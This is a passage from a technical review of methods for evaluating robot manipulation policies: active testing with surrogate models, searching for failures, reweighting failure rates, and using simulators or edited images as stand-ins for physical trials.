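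BALD depends on what we count as a parameter. If the kernel is fixed and only the performance function is unknown, BALD equals $\tfrac12\log(1+\sigma_t^2(x)/\sigma_n^2)$. This rises with the standard deviation, so BALD also leads to a trial at position 1.5. If the unknown is instead whether the length scale is 0.3 or 0.6, BALD is higher at 0.5 than at 1.5. At 1.5, the two length scales give similar predictions, 1.00 ± 1.00 and 0.66 ± 0.97, so a trial there would hardly help to decide between them. At 0.5, the prediction is 1.00 ± 0.87 with the shorter length scale and 1.00 ± 0.42 with the longer one, so a score of 0 or 2 would be evidence for the shorter.

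With several factors, the most direct way to learn one factor's length scale is to run a trial that differs from an earlier one only in that factor. Hvarfner and colleagues found that BALD therefore tends to line trials up along the axes of the space, and to repeat a configuration when the noise level is uncertain. NIPV spreads trials out but may leave the length scales poorly known.

The best condition to test next also depends on the target conditions. If only positions 0 to 1 matter, but the evaluator can place the block anywhere up to 1.5, NIPV and EPIG are highest at 0.5. PSD stays highest at 1.5, as does BALD with a fixed kernel. An evaluator with a good estimate of $p(x)$, the share of the time each configuration comes up in practice, can use it as the target distribution for NIPV or EPIG. Liao and colleagues gave every configuration equal weight and included only those the arm could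 reach, so BALD couldn't choose tests far from the conditions of interest.

### Choosing among policies and tasks

Anwar and colleagues used active testing to estimate how well each of several policies performs on each of several tasks. Each candidate test was therefore a policy–task pair instead of a combination of object position, table height and camera viewpoint.

The evaluator first runs every policy three times on one random task and fits a neural network to the results. Dropout then gives ten different predictions for each policy-task pair, and the BALD score is highest for the pairs where those predictions disagree most. The evaluator runs the pair with the highest score three times, adds the results, refits the network and repeats the process. One choice in ten is random, which gives some protection if the scores are a poor guide to where data is needed.

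They also counted the cost of changing the setup. Switching to a new task may mean clearing the table and fetching other objects, while switching to another policy usually means changing a setting in software. For a sequence of $L$ evaluations on tasks $T_1, \dots, T_L$, the total cost is

$$c_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} c_{\text{eval}}(T_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} c_{\text{switch}}(T_i, T_{i+1}).$$

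To keep this low, they divide the information from each candidate by a term that grows with the cost of switching to it:

$$\alpha(\pi, T) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{BALD}}(\pi, T)}{\lambda\, c_{\text{switch}}(T_{\text{current}}, T) + 1}.$$

The evaluator sets $\lambda$. Suppose another trial on the current task would give 0.3 nats and a trial on a new task would give 0.6, at a switching cost of 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the new task's rating is 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the evaluator stays with the current task. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rating is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so the evaluator switches.

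This formula accounts only for the next trial. Once the operator has set up a new task, further trials on it take little extra effort, but the formula counts all the effort of switching against the first one. It may therefore keep an evaluator on the same task for too long, although more trials on that task become less valuable as results accumulate.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method by replaying existing results from physical robots and simulators. In the published version, they report "a 50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance" for a fixed amount of evaluation effort, which presumably means that the estimates' error halved. That would be a large gain, since halving the error of a simple average takes four times as many trials. This result can't be compared directly with the 20 to 40 trials in the study by Liao and colleagues, who chose configurations for a single policy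 and ignored the effort of switching between them.

### Savings in the replayed trials

Liao and colleagues simulated active testing using the results of their full evaluation. Whenever the loop chose a configuration, they looked up its recorded score. They repeated the simulation several times and compared each surrogate's predictions with the full results. As a baseline, they fitted a GP to randomly chosen trials.

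Active testing typically matched random testing's lowest root mean squared error with 20 to 40 fewer trials. It matched random testing's best log-likelihood with 50 to 65 fewer trials. At one minute per trial, matching the root mean squared error takes 20 to 40 fewer minutes per task.

The results also varied less from run to run with active testing. This is useful because evaluators usually run an evaluation only once, and an unlucky random sample could fall mostly in easy or difficult areas. Consistent results can still be inaccurate, however. If the surrogate's predictions for some corner of the table are wrong but have low uncertainty, every run may include too few trials there.

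Liao and colleagues first compared acquisition functions using a GP as the surrogate. PSD, NIPV and BALD all did well on error, but BALD had the best log-likelihood. They then compared surrogates using BALD. A deep ensemble of four networks reduced the error fastest and was also competitive on log-likelihood. The GP was competitive only on error, and the mixture density network only on log-likelihood. They conclude that a deep ensemble with BALD is the best combination overall.

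The way the methods were compared makes the savings less certain. If random testing was at its best around trial 100, active testing reached the same log-likelihood by about trial 35 to 50, which is 5 to 20 trials after the random start. Some of this gain may come from the surrogate rather than the choice of trials, because random testing always used a GP while some active methods used neural networks. Fitting the same deep ensemble to randomly chosen trials would separate the two effects.

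The other problem is that Liao and colleagues compared six combinations and picked the best one on the same three tasks. An evaluator with a new robot has to pick a combination before seeing any results, and may not pick the best one for that robot. A typical combination is therefore a better guide to what to expect than the best one.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training conditions

Liao and colleagues compared the surrogate's predictions after 100 trials with the full results. The predicted averages were close to the true ones for conditions in the policy's training data, and also for the two new quadrants of the table, the new table height, the new camera position and combinations of these.

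This supports using a surrogate to measure how well a policy generalises, but average scores are much easier to predict than scores for individual configurations. Of 100 random trials on the cup task, about 33 would use the back-right camera. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, their average would have a standard error of 0.17 points, even without a surrogate. The surrogate is more helpful for small groups. Only about one configuration in 18 has new values for position, height and camera all at once, so 100 random trials would include five or six of them.

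### Using the map to collect demonstrations

One reason to map a policy's performance is to decide where to record more demonstrations. Liao and colleagues tried two strategies for this on the cup and pot tasks. In "Observed Failures", they recorded new demonstrations at the configurations where the policy had failed during active testing. In "Certain Failures", they took the 30% of configurations where the surrogate's predictions were least uncertain and recorded demonstrations at those with the lowest predicted scores, whether or not they had run a trial there.

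Both strategies used the same number of configurations, 24 in the pot task. The team fine-tuned π0 again on the old and new demonstrations together, then fully evaluated each new policy. To keep this manageable, they used only part of each factor space.

| | Cup task (maximum 3) | Pot task (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations in the test | 108 | 218 |
| Average score before | 0.52 | 3.08 |
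| Gain from observed failures | 0.61 | 1.29 |
| Gain from predicted failures | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The averages before and both gains for the pot task come from averaging the published results for each combination of camera and table height.

In both tasks, collecting demonstrations at observed failures worked better than collecting them at predicted failures, even though the policy had done worse at the predicted failures in the cup task, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.50 at the observed ones. Almost every configuration that received new demonstrations improved or stayed the same, and the gains were similar with either strategy. The advantage came from configurations that received none. Liao and colleagues conclude that demonstrations at the observed failures generalised better to the rest of the space.

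They don't establish why, but the spread of the demonstrations might explain it. The average score at the observed failures in the cup task, 0.50, was almost the same as the average over all 108 configurations. The policy failed nearly everywhere, so its observed failures were probably scattered across the space. Configurations with confident and very low predictions are more likely to cluster around a few bad trials, so demonstrations there would cover less of the space. Recording the same number of demonstrations at random configurations would test this explanation. Without that comparison, we also can't tell whether looking for failures helped at all.

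Scores were much harder to improve under some conditions than others. In the pot task, the surrogate-based strategy put most of its demonstrations at the lower table height, but scores there rose by only 0.49 points with the camera at the back and 0.08 with it on the right. At the higher table height, they rose by 0.78 and 0.84, respectively. A low score alone is therefore not enough to predict whether more demonstrations would fix the policy's weakness.

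Scores also fell at a few configurations, even though the policy had more training data. Liao and colleagues suggest that adding demonstrations in one region can hurt performance in another because it changes the mix of training conditions. This is plausible, but each configuration was tested only once before and once after fine-tuning, so a few scores might have fallen by chance. Chance might also explain the differences between strategies, since each gain comes from a single round of fine-tuning.

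### Would more factors increase the savings?

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that random testing was a strong baseline. Most, but not all, of their active methods matched or beat it. Random trials are hard to beat in a small space because they cover it fairly evenly. With only three factors, a GP can estimate the results for many untested conditions wherever the trials fall.

They suggest that active testing might have a larger advantage with more factors, wider factor ranges and a wider score range than 0 to 6, the widest they tested. But the surrogate gets worse as factors are added, and an acquisition function based on a poor surrogate can waste trials. The advantage probably grows if only a few factors matter and the surrogate can identify them early. If all of them matter, 100 trials may be too few for either method.

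Another advantage of random testing is that the plain average of its scores estimates the policy's average performance. This average is not a reliable estimate when trials are chosen actively, because the acquisition function may have selected unusually difficult or easy configurations.

### Counting minutes instead of trials

An operator can move a block in a few seconds, but moving a camera or changing the height of a table takes longer. The study's one-minute average comes from the full evaluation, in which an operator could test every block position before moving the camera or adjusting the table. In a live version of the loop, the camera position and table height could change from one trial to the next, which would add setup time.

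Suppose a trial takes 1 minute, moving the camera takes 2 and changing the table height takes 3 (these times are invented). An evaluator who draws 100 random configurations in advance can group them by height and then by camera position. With three heights and three camera positions, covering all nine combinations takes two height changes and six camera moves. These add 18 minutes to the 100 minutes of trials, for a total of 118 minutes.

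Suppose that active testing reaches the same accuracy after 70 trials. The 30 random trials at the start can be sorted too, and take 48 minutes including the changes. If the other 40 switch between cameras and heights as often as random draws do, a camera move and a height change are each needed two-thirds of the time. Those changes take 133 minutes and the 40 trials themselves take another 40, which brings the whole evaluation to 221 minutes. Active testing saves 30 trials but takes almost twice as long.

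Liao and colleagues mention earlier work on limiting the effort of switching between conditions, but set it aside because it compares policies rather than estimating the performance of one. The operator has to move the camera in either case. The formula from Anwar and colleagues would help, as would choosing trials in batches. The variance formulas for a GP don't depend on the scores, so after the random start the evaluator can choose 40 further trials at once, sort them, and go through the nine combinations a second time in reverse order. This would take 106 minutes in total, saving 12, provided that refitting the surrogate only once doesn't make the choices much worse.

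Better equipment could remove much of the work of switching between conditions. The evaluator could mount three cameras permanently and select one in software for each trial, and a motorised table could change height while the operator resets the objects. Switching takes no effort in a simulator, so the number of trials is the right measure there.

### When to repeat a trial

The replay also relied on the assumption that π0's randomness is negligible. Liao and colleagues don't report how often the scores differed when they repeated a configuration. Every replay used the same recorded score for each configuration, so the run-to-run variation they measured leaves out π0's randomness.

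Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, show how to weigh repeated trials against new configurations. Their benchmark has mobile robots open doors and drawers and move objects in an IKEA shelf, which a random generator lays out differently each time. If an evaluator tests $K$ random configurations $J$ times each, the variance of the measured success rate is

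$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 + B/J}{K}.$$

$\sigma_{\text{conf}}^2$ measures how much the true success rate varies between configurations, and $B$ measures the randomness of trials within a configuration. Repeating trials in the same configurations reduces only the $B$ term, while adding configurations reduces both terms.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds half the time overall, with $\sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 = 0.15$ and $B = 0.10$. Testing 60 configurations once each gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Testing 12 configurations five times each also takes 60 trials but gives 11.9 points. With these values, testing each configuration twice is better than testing it once only if setting up a new configuration takes more than three times as long as running a trial.

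This supports the decision to run one trial per configuration, even if π0 is somewhat random. The formula is for an average, but the argument also applies to a map, because a trial at one position also helps predict the score at neighbouring positions. A few repeats are still useful for estimating the noise. If the surrogate underestimates it, one lucky success can make a whole area look safe.

There is some evidence that randomness affects scores on single tasks more than overall scores. Chen and colleagues evaluated three policies three times each on RoboDojo's 18 physical tasks. Overall scores were stable, but scores on several tasks varied more between rounds, especially tasks with few trials, a lot of contact or several stages. Small differences in object placement contributed to this variation, so the policies didn't cause all of it.

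*JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents based on GPT-6, takes a simpler approach to repeats. It runs the 23 most variable of its 42 tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one, for 111 episodes. Scores from this set varied less than scores from running every task three times, which takes 126 episodes. The evaluator fixes the layouts in advance, so no surrogate is needed and every design runs on the same ones. But the evaluator has to know beforehand which tasks vary most, and those may differ for another policy.

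### Stopping early when comparing policies

Snyder and colleagues object that active learning approaches are "not statistically rigorous, particularly in small-data regimes". A surrogate's error bars depend on its assumptions about how performance varies, and an evaluator with 100 trials can hardly check them. Liao and colleagues could check their predictions only because they had run a full evaluation.

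For the narrower question of whether a new policy is better than an old one, Snyder and colleagues save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score $X_0 = 1$. In round $n$, both policies run once and receive scores $r_{1,n}$ (new) and $r_{0,n}$ (old) between 0 and 1. The evidence then becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr],$$

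where $\xi_{n-1}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier rounds. The evaluator declares the new policy better once $X_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If the new policy is no better, $X_n$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every round without raising the risk of a false alarm.

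With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so eight such rounds in a row are enough. Graded scores can speed this up because they increase the evidence when both policies fail but the new one gets further, whereas success-or-failure scores leave it unchanged. On recorded evaluations with more than 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size.

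N-SCORE doesn't produce a map of where a policy fails, so it can't replace active testing for an evaluator who needs one. The evaluator also can't simply apply N-SCORE's stopping rule to actively chosen trials, because the 5% guarantee assumes that trials come from the conditions over which the policies are being compared. If an acquisition function keeps selecting table positions where the new policy happens to be stronger, the evidence can reach 20 even though the old policy is better on average.

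## How can an evaluator search for failures on purpose?

An evaluator who mainly wants to find failures can choose trials that look likely to fail. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA. The policy failed in 35.6% of randomly chosen scenes and in 65.3% of the scenes selected by their search. The policy was the same in both cases, so the drop in success rate described in the paper's summary, from 64.4% to 34.7%, comes only from the choice of scenes.

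### Worst case, boundary and probability

A search can try to find the worst case, try to find the boundary between success and failure, or estimate the overall probability of failure. Suppose a robot fails more often as a cup gets closer to one corner of the table.

A worst-case search moves towards that corner and then tends to stay there. It shows how badly the robot can do, but not how large the failure region is or whether there is another one elsewhere. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies the tendency to converge on a single failure as the main drawback of such methods.

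A boundary search runs trials where the robot succeeds about half the time. An operator can use the result to mark out a safe zone for the cup, but learns little about what happens deep in the corner.

To estimate the probability of failure, the evaluator also has to consider how often the cup stands in each place. If the cup is almost never in the corner, the evaluator should put it elsewhere in most trials, even if the robot always breaks it in the corner.

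*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that one method can serve several purposes, because an evaluator who estimates how failures are distributed will also find individual failures and can identify the most likely one. This is reasonable when the evaluator can run many trials, but estimating the whole distribution accurately takes far more trials than finding one failure.

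### Searching for the worst case

Much of this work comes from driving and aviation, where failures of a mature system are too rare to find by random testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how engineers treat the search as an optimisation problem. They measure how far each simulated run was from failure, then look for conditions that reduce that distance. For two aircraft, the measure can be the distance between them at their closest point. A search can then progress from a miss of 2,000 feet to one of 900 before finding a collision, even though a pass-or-fail test would give both runs the same result. A robot evaluator can use graded scores or the gripper's distance from the object in the same way.

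In traffic, conditions also change during a run, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose a disturbance at each step. The agent's reward is the log probability of that disturbance, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the agent learns to prefer likely failures. For example, a crash that needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each (0.01 together) gives a higher total reward than one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001.

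Robot searches often change only the starting conditions. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, change the shape of the object:

1. A person or a vision-language model selects a few "handle" points on the object's 3D model that can move, and "anchor" points that must stay in place.
2. The software shifts the handle points by random amounts and bends the surface smoothly to follow them.
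3. A simulator runs the policy on each deformed object from many starting positions.
4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, shifts some of their handle points again and repeats the process.

The tested policies were built for single tasks, so they are not generalist policies. The table shows the largest relative drop in success, so a 50% drop would take a policy from 90% success to 45%. In the last column, the average distance the handle points can move is limited.

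| Task | Model chose the points | Person chose the points | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, from its known position | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, from 3D sensor data | 78% | 72% | 43% |

Each result is the lowest score among many shapes, so chance probably explains part of the drop. Random changes to the handle points lowered grasping success by 65%, compared with 76% for the full search, so most of the drop came from deforming the objects rather than from optimising the changes.

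The failures found in simulation also occurred on physical robots. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two deformed plugs and ran 40 trials with each. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55%, close to the simulated 25% and 45%. In 20 grasping trials per object, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. After further training in simulation on the deformed plugs, the insertion policy succeeded in 90% and 82.5% of trials with the physical ones.

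### Learning where failures are likely

A surrogate model can also guide the search. Kanwal and colleagues asked VLAs to pick up one of seven objects and ran 200 trials per search. For each trial, their method generates random scenes and sorts them by distance from earlier ones. It then runs the first scene in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicts a failure. A second version rates each scene by

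$$\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\,d,$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ is the scaled distance from earlier trials. The weight $\alpha$ rises from near 0 to 0.85, so the search explores first and concentrates on likely failures later. This version worked best on π0, where it raised the share of failures from 54.0% to 73.7%.

A search that chose scenes only for their distance from earlier ones, without predictions, found failures in 36.5% of GR00T's trials, about the same as random choice. But the distance term may keep a search from repeating one failure. Versions guided by a single decision tree sometimes concentrated too much on the dominant failure regions.

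*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) searches for failures without running the robot at each step. A neural network is first trained on labelled successes and failures, so that scenes with the same outcome get similar embeddings. An agent then learns by reinforcement learning to move through this space towards failures. At each step, it receives the outcome of the nearest labelled trial. This saves a lot of robot time, but the agent can't learn about a kind of failure that no labelled trial resembles.

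In one test, the agent had to identify which of two scenes was the failure. It was right about 81% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o with five examples and 50% for guessing. On simulated changes missing from its training data, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%. It also correctly ranked four objects, including one it had not seen, by how likely a physical UR5e arm was to fail with them, though a random order would be right one time in 24.

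Training on the failures it selected improved a cube-lifting policy from 67.9% to 92.8% with 1.3 gigabytes of data. Training on all known failures used 9 gigabytes and improved the policy to 85.5%.

### Searching for the boundary

*ROBOGATE* maps where a simulated pick-and-place task changes from success to failure. It varies eight factors: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, centre of mass and placement, the number of obstacles, and errors in the arm's joint positions. It doesn't vary camera viewpoint, and the policy it tests is a scripted controller, not a VLA.

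The first stage covers the space broadly with 10,000 trials on a Franka arm. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each continuous factor into as many slices as there are trials and samples from every slice once. Another 10,000 trials use a UR5e arm with a suction gripper and vary only five factors. The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of its trials and the UR5e in 74.3%.

The second stage runs 10,000 more trials on the Franka, closer to the boundary:

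1. Divide each continuous factor's range into ten equal bins and calculate the success rate in each.
2. Find the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%, and keep the range from the lowest of these to the highest.
3. Draw new configurations from the narrowed ranges, always with at least one obstacle.
4. Take 30% of them from a region with low friction and heavy objects, where success changes most steeply.

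A logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success from the factors, then gives a formula for the boundary. For an object of mass $m$ in kilograms, the friction coefficient at which the robot succeeds half the time is

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

This is about 0.43 for a 100-gram object. For a 1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.82, although the value in the paper's text is 0.62. The robot still fails half the time on the curve, so an operator would need a large margin above it. The paper's deployment test requires a success rate of at least 92%.

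The second stage was less focused than intended. Only 31.1% of its trials fell where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, compared with the roughly 40% predicted in the paper for even sampling of the narrowed ranges. One reason may be that each bin is based on a single factor. A bin with 50% success can contain light objects that the robot always picks up and heavy ones that it always drops, with few configurations near the boundary between success and failure.

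*ROBOGATE* also tested seven VLAs, but only on a fixed set of 68 scenarios. All seven failed every time, while a scripted controller always succeeded. One of the seven was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65% on LIBERO-Spatial. The paper attributes this model's failure to differences between the two simulators. It argues that the scripted controller's success rules out a fault in the test system, but that controller presumably doesn't need camera images, so its success doesn't rule out a fault in how the VLAs received them. A boundary search can't help with a policy that never succeeds.

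### From a search to a failure rate

The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of trials in the first stage, 63.9% in the second and 48.6% overall. The robot and its controller stayed the same, so the difference comes from the choice of conditions. Even the first-stage rate doesn't predict the success rate in a real factory, because the friction and mass of the factory's parts won't be spread evenly over the ranges in the study.

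If the evaluator knows how often each condition comes up in use, reweighting can correct for the search. Suppose an evaluator aims half of 100 trials at a region that makes up 5% of deployment. The policy fails in 8 out of 10 trials inside the region and 1 out of 10 outside it. The raw failure rate is

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 45\%.$$

In deployment, the region comes up only 5% of the time, so the expected failure rate is

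$$0.05 \times 80\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 13.5\%.$$

Importance sampling does this calculation trial by trial. If $p(x)$ is the probability of configuration $x$ in deployment and $q(x)$ is the probability that the search chooses it, each result gets the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated failure rate from $n$ trials is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the example, trials inside the region get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and those outside it a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The 40 failures inside the region then count as 4 and the 5 outside as 9.5, which again gives 13.5 out of 100.

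The search must have some chance of choosing every configuration where the policy might fail. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a learned risk score to choose scenarios for training robots, and mix in a small uniform probability so that every scenario can be chosen. They note that reweighting can change how much the chosen scenarios count, but can't recover scenarios that the search never selected.

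### The cost of large weights

A correct average can still be imprecise. The table shows the standard error of the reweighted failure rate after 100 trials, for different shares of trials aimed at the 5% region. The first policy is the one from the example. The second also fails 80% of the time inside the region, but only once in 1,000 trials outside it.

| Share of trials aimed at the region | First policy (true rate 13.5%) | Second policy (true rate 4.1%) |
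|---|---|---|
| 5% (random testing) | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 4.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 90% | 9.4 points | 1.0 points |

For the first policy, aiming half the trials at the region gives a worse estimate than random testing does, because most of this policy's failures in deployment happen outside the region, where the search runs fewer trials. For the second policy, nearly all failures happen inside the region, so the same search reduces the error by about two-thirds.

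In the 90% row, each trial outside the region has a weight of 9.5, so a single failure there raises the estimate by 9.5 percentage points. A common warning sign is a small effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which here is about 11 for 100 trials.

Mixing in ordinary random trials keeps the weights small. If half the trials come from the deployment distribution, $q(x)$ is at least half of $p(x)$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2.

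### Reweighting adaptive choices

In an adaptive search, the chance of choosing a configuration changes after every result. The evaluator also usually picks from a finite list without repeats. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use an estimator for this situation, which earlier work on active learning had introduced. For $M$ trials from a list of $N$ configurations, it is

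$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

$L_m$ is the loss on trial $m$, for example 1 for a failure, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator chose the trial's configuration from those remaining. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repeated evaluations would approach the true mean over the list.

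If every remaining configuration is equally likely to be chosen, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. For the cup task from the study by Liao and colleagues, with 804 configurations and 100 trials, the first configuration chosen has a weight of 0.30 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random choice, and 8.9 if it was only a tenth as likely. To limit the weights, Kossen and colleagues give every configuration a minimum probability.

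The formula requires the evaluator to choose configurations at random with known probabilities. Liao and colleagues always ran the highest-rated configuration, so their results can't be reweighted. To use the formula, they would have to draw each configuration at random, giving higher-rated ones a higher probability.

Kossen and colleagues choose each test case with probability proportional to the loss that a surrogate model predicts for it. If those predictions were perfect, a single case would be enough to calculate the exact average loss. On image classifiers, their method needed about a quarter to half as many labels as random testing to estimate the average loss equally accurately. The active-learning method BALD did worse than a simple rule based on total uncertainty, because it avoids cases with random outcomes, which also contribute to the average loss.

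The gain may be smaller for a robot policy whose outcomes are partly random. For the first policy in the table, choosing trials in proportion to the predicted failure rate would put 30% of them in the region and do no better than random testing. The optimal probabilities are proportional to $p(x)$ times the square root of the failure rate. They put 13% of trials in the region, but reduce the standard error only from 3.4 to 3.2 points.

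### Could these failures happen?

A developer may object that a search finds failures no customer will ever see, and some of the scenes it finds may be physically impossible. *ROBOGATE* varies mass and size separately, so its possible test conditions include a 2-kilogram object 2 centimetres across. A cube of that size and mass would be about 11 times as dense as osmium, the densest natural element. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points in their embedding space may not correspond to any physically possible scene.

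Evaluators can restrict the search to avoid this. Goel and colleagues limit how far the handle points can move on average. If a candidate moves them by an average of 5 millimetres and the limit is 2 millimetres, the method multiplies every movement by 0.4. The printed plugs show that such objects can exist and cause failures, but evaluators would need data on how much real plugs vary to show that a factory would ever make one.

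A possible failure may still be rare. If the evaluator has an estimate of $p(x)$, the search can favour likely failures, as adaptive stress testing does. But dropping a sponge once a day may matter less than knocking over a pan of hot oil once a year, so the evaluator should record each failure's consequences separately from its probability.

### When the search finds nothing

A policy may still have failures even if a search finds none. The search may have concentrated on the wrong part of the space, or its surrogate may have wrongly predicted success in a region without any trials. The failures may also depend on a factor nobody varied, such as lighting in a search over object shapes.

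Search trials don't support the same statistical limit on the failure rate as random trials, because the evaluator drew them from a different distribution. A common alternative is to measure how well the trials cover the search space. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no tested point. A large empty ball shows where a failure region could remain hidden. But its size depends on how the evaluator scales the factors, and a small failure region can fit between closely spaced trials.

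An evaluator can also check whether the search finds failures that are already known. The full results from Liao and colleagues would allow such a test. The evaluator would hide the scores, let the search request them one at a time, and count how many of the known failure regions it finds in 100 trials. If it often misses them, a search that finds no failures in a new policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

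## Can simulators, video models or edited images stand in for robot trials?

Software can predict how a policy will perform in a condition that nobody has set up on a robot. The evaluator can edit the robot's camera images, generate a video of the trial, or run the policy in a physics simulator. These stand-ins often predict average results well, including which of several policies is best overall. There is much less evidence that they are accurate for a particular object position or camera viewpoint, and a map of the factor space requires that accuracy.

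### Editing the robot's camera images

RoboART, the method in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicts a success rate from edited photographs:

1. The evaluator collects camera images from the start of ordinary trials and describes a change in words, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the table.
2. An image generator, Imagen 3, makes four edited versions of each image. A vision-language model picks the best one, or discards the image if no version shows the requested change.
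3. The policy's neural network turns each edited image into an embedding. The software measures how far this embedding lies from those of the most similar training images.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly. The predicted success rate is the share of images that are not anomalies.

For an edited image $o$ and a training image $o_i$, with embeddings $\phi(o)$ and $\phi(o_i)$, the distance is

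$$1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert},$$

averaged over the five or ten nearest training images. The threshold comes from unedited images. If the policy succeeds in 65% of normal trials, the evaluator sets the threshold so that about 35% of normal images count as anomalies. If blue light then pushes 90 of 100 images over the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%. This procedure makes the prediction right for normal conditions. For changed conditions, it assumes that the policy fails about as often as its view looks unfamiliar.

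The team tested RoboART on two policies that grasp objects with a Kuka arm. Both succeeded in about 65% of normal trials. The twelve changed conditions were three colours of light, three colours of tabletop, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. The team ran at least 20 trials per policy in each condition, for a total of more than 500 physical trials. The predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, and the rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7. RoboART correctly predicted that one policy would still work with a person nearby but not at the new table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut that policy's success rate to about 10%.

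The paper describes errors of this size as roughly what noise would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That seems right for only one of the policies. Even if every true success rate were 50%, where noise is greatest, chance variation in 20 trials and 100 edited images would produce an average error of just under 10 points. The other policy's 19-point error must include some real prediction error.

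Better image editing might not remove this error. When the team ran the anomaly detector on real photographs of the changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. The main source of error may therefore be the assumption that unfamiliar scenes cause failures. But the team had only about 20 real photographs per condition, which also made these predictions noisier.

The predictions also helped the team decide which demonstrations to record. They collected about 100 in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success: blue light, the new table height and a blue tabletop. After fine-tuning, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other light and tabletop colours, for which the policy had no new data. These multiples are large partly because the initial success rates were low. A sevenfold gain is possible only from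 a rate of 14% or less. The paper reports no comparison with 300 demonstrations from other conditions, so we can't tell how much the predictions contributed.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies of video models and simulators report two numbers. The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how close the predicted and real success rates come to a straight-line relationship, with 1 for a perfect line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the mistakes in a ranking are. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and predicted rates $\hat R_i$, it is

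$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[(\hat R_i < \hat R_j)\neq(R_i < R_j)\bigr].$$

The last factor is 1 if the stand-in puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the simulator swaps policies B and C:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest real gap to a misordered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
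| A | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.10 |
| C | 50% | 35% | 0.10 |

The MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 ≈ 0.067. Ranking B and C in the wrong order adds little because they are almost equally good. If the simulator had reversed A and C, each would have contributed 0.30.

The correlation in this example is 0.84, even though the simulated rates are 15 to 30 points too low. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. These measures are useful for choosing between policies, but a buyer who needs a robot that succeeds 90% of the time also needs to know the average error in the simulated rates.

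### Generating a video of the trial

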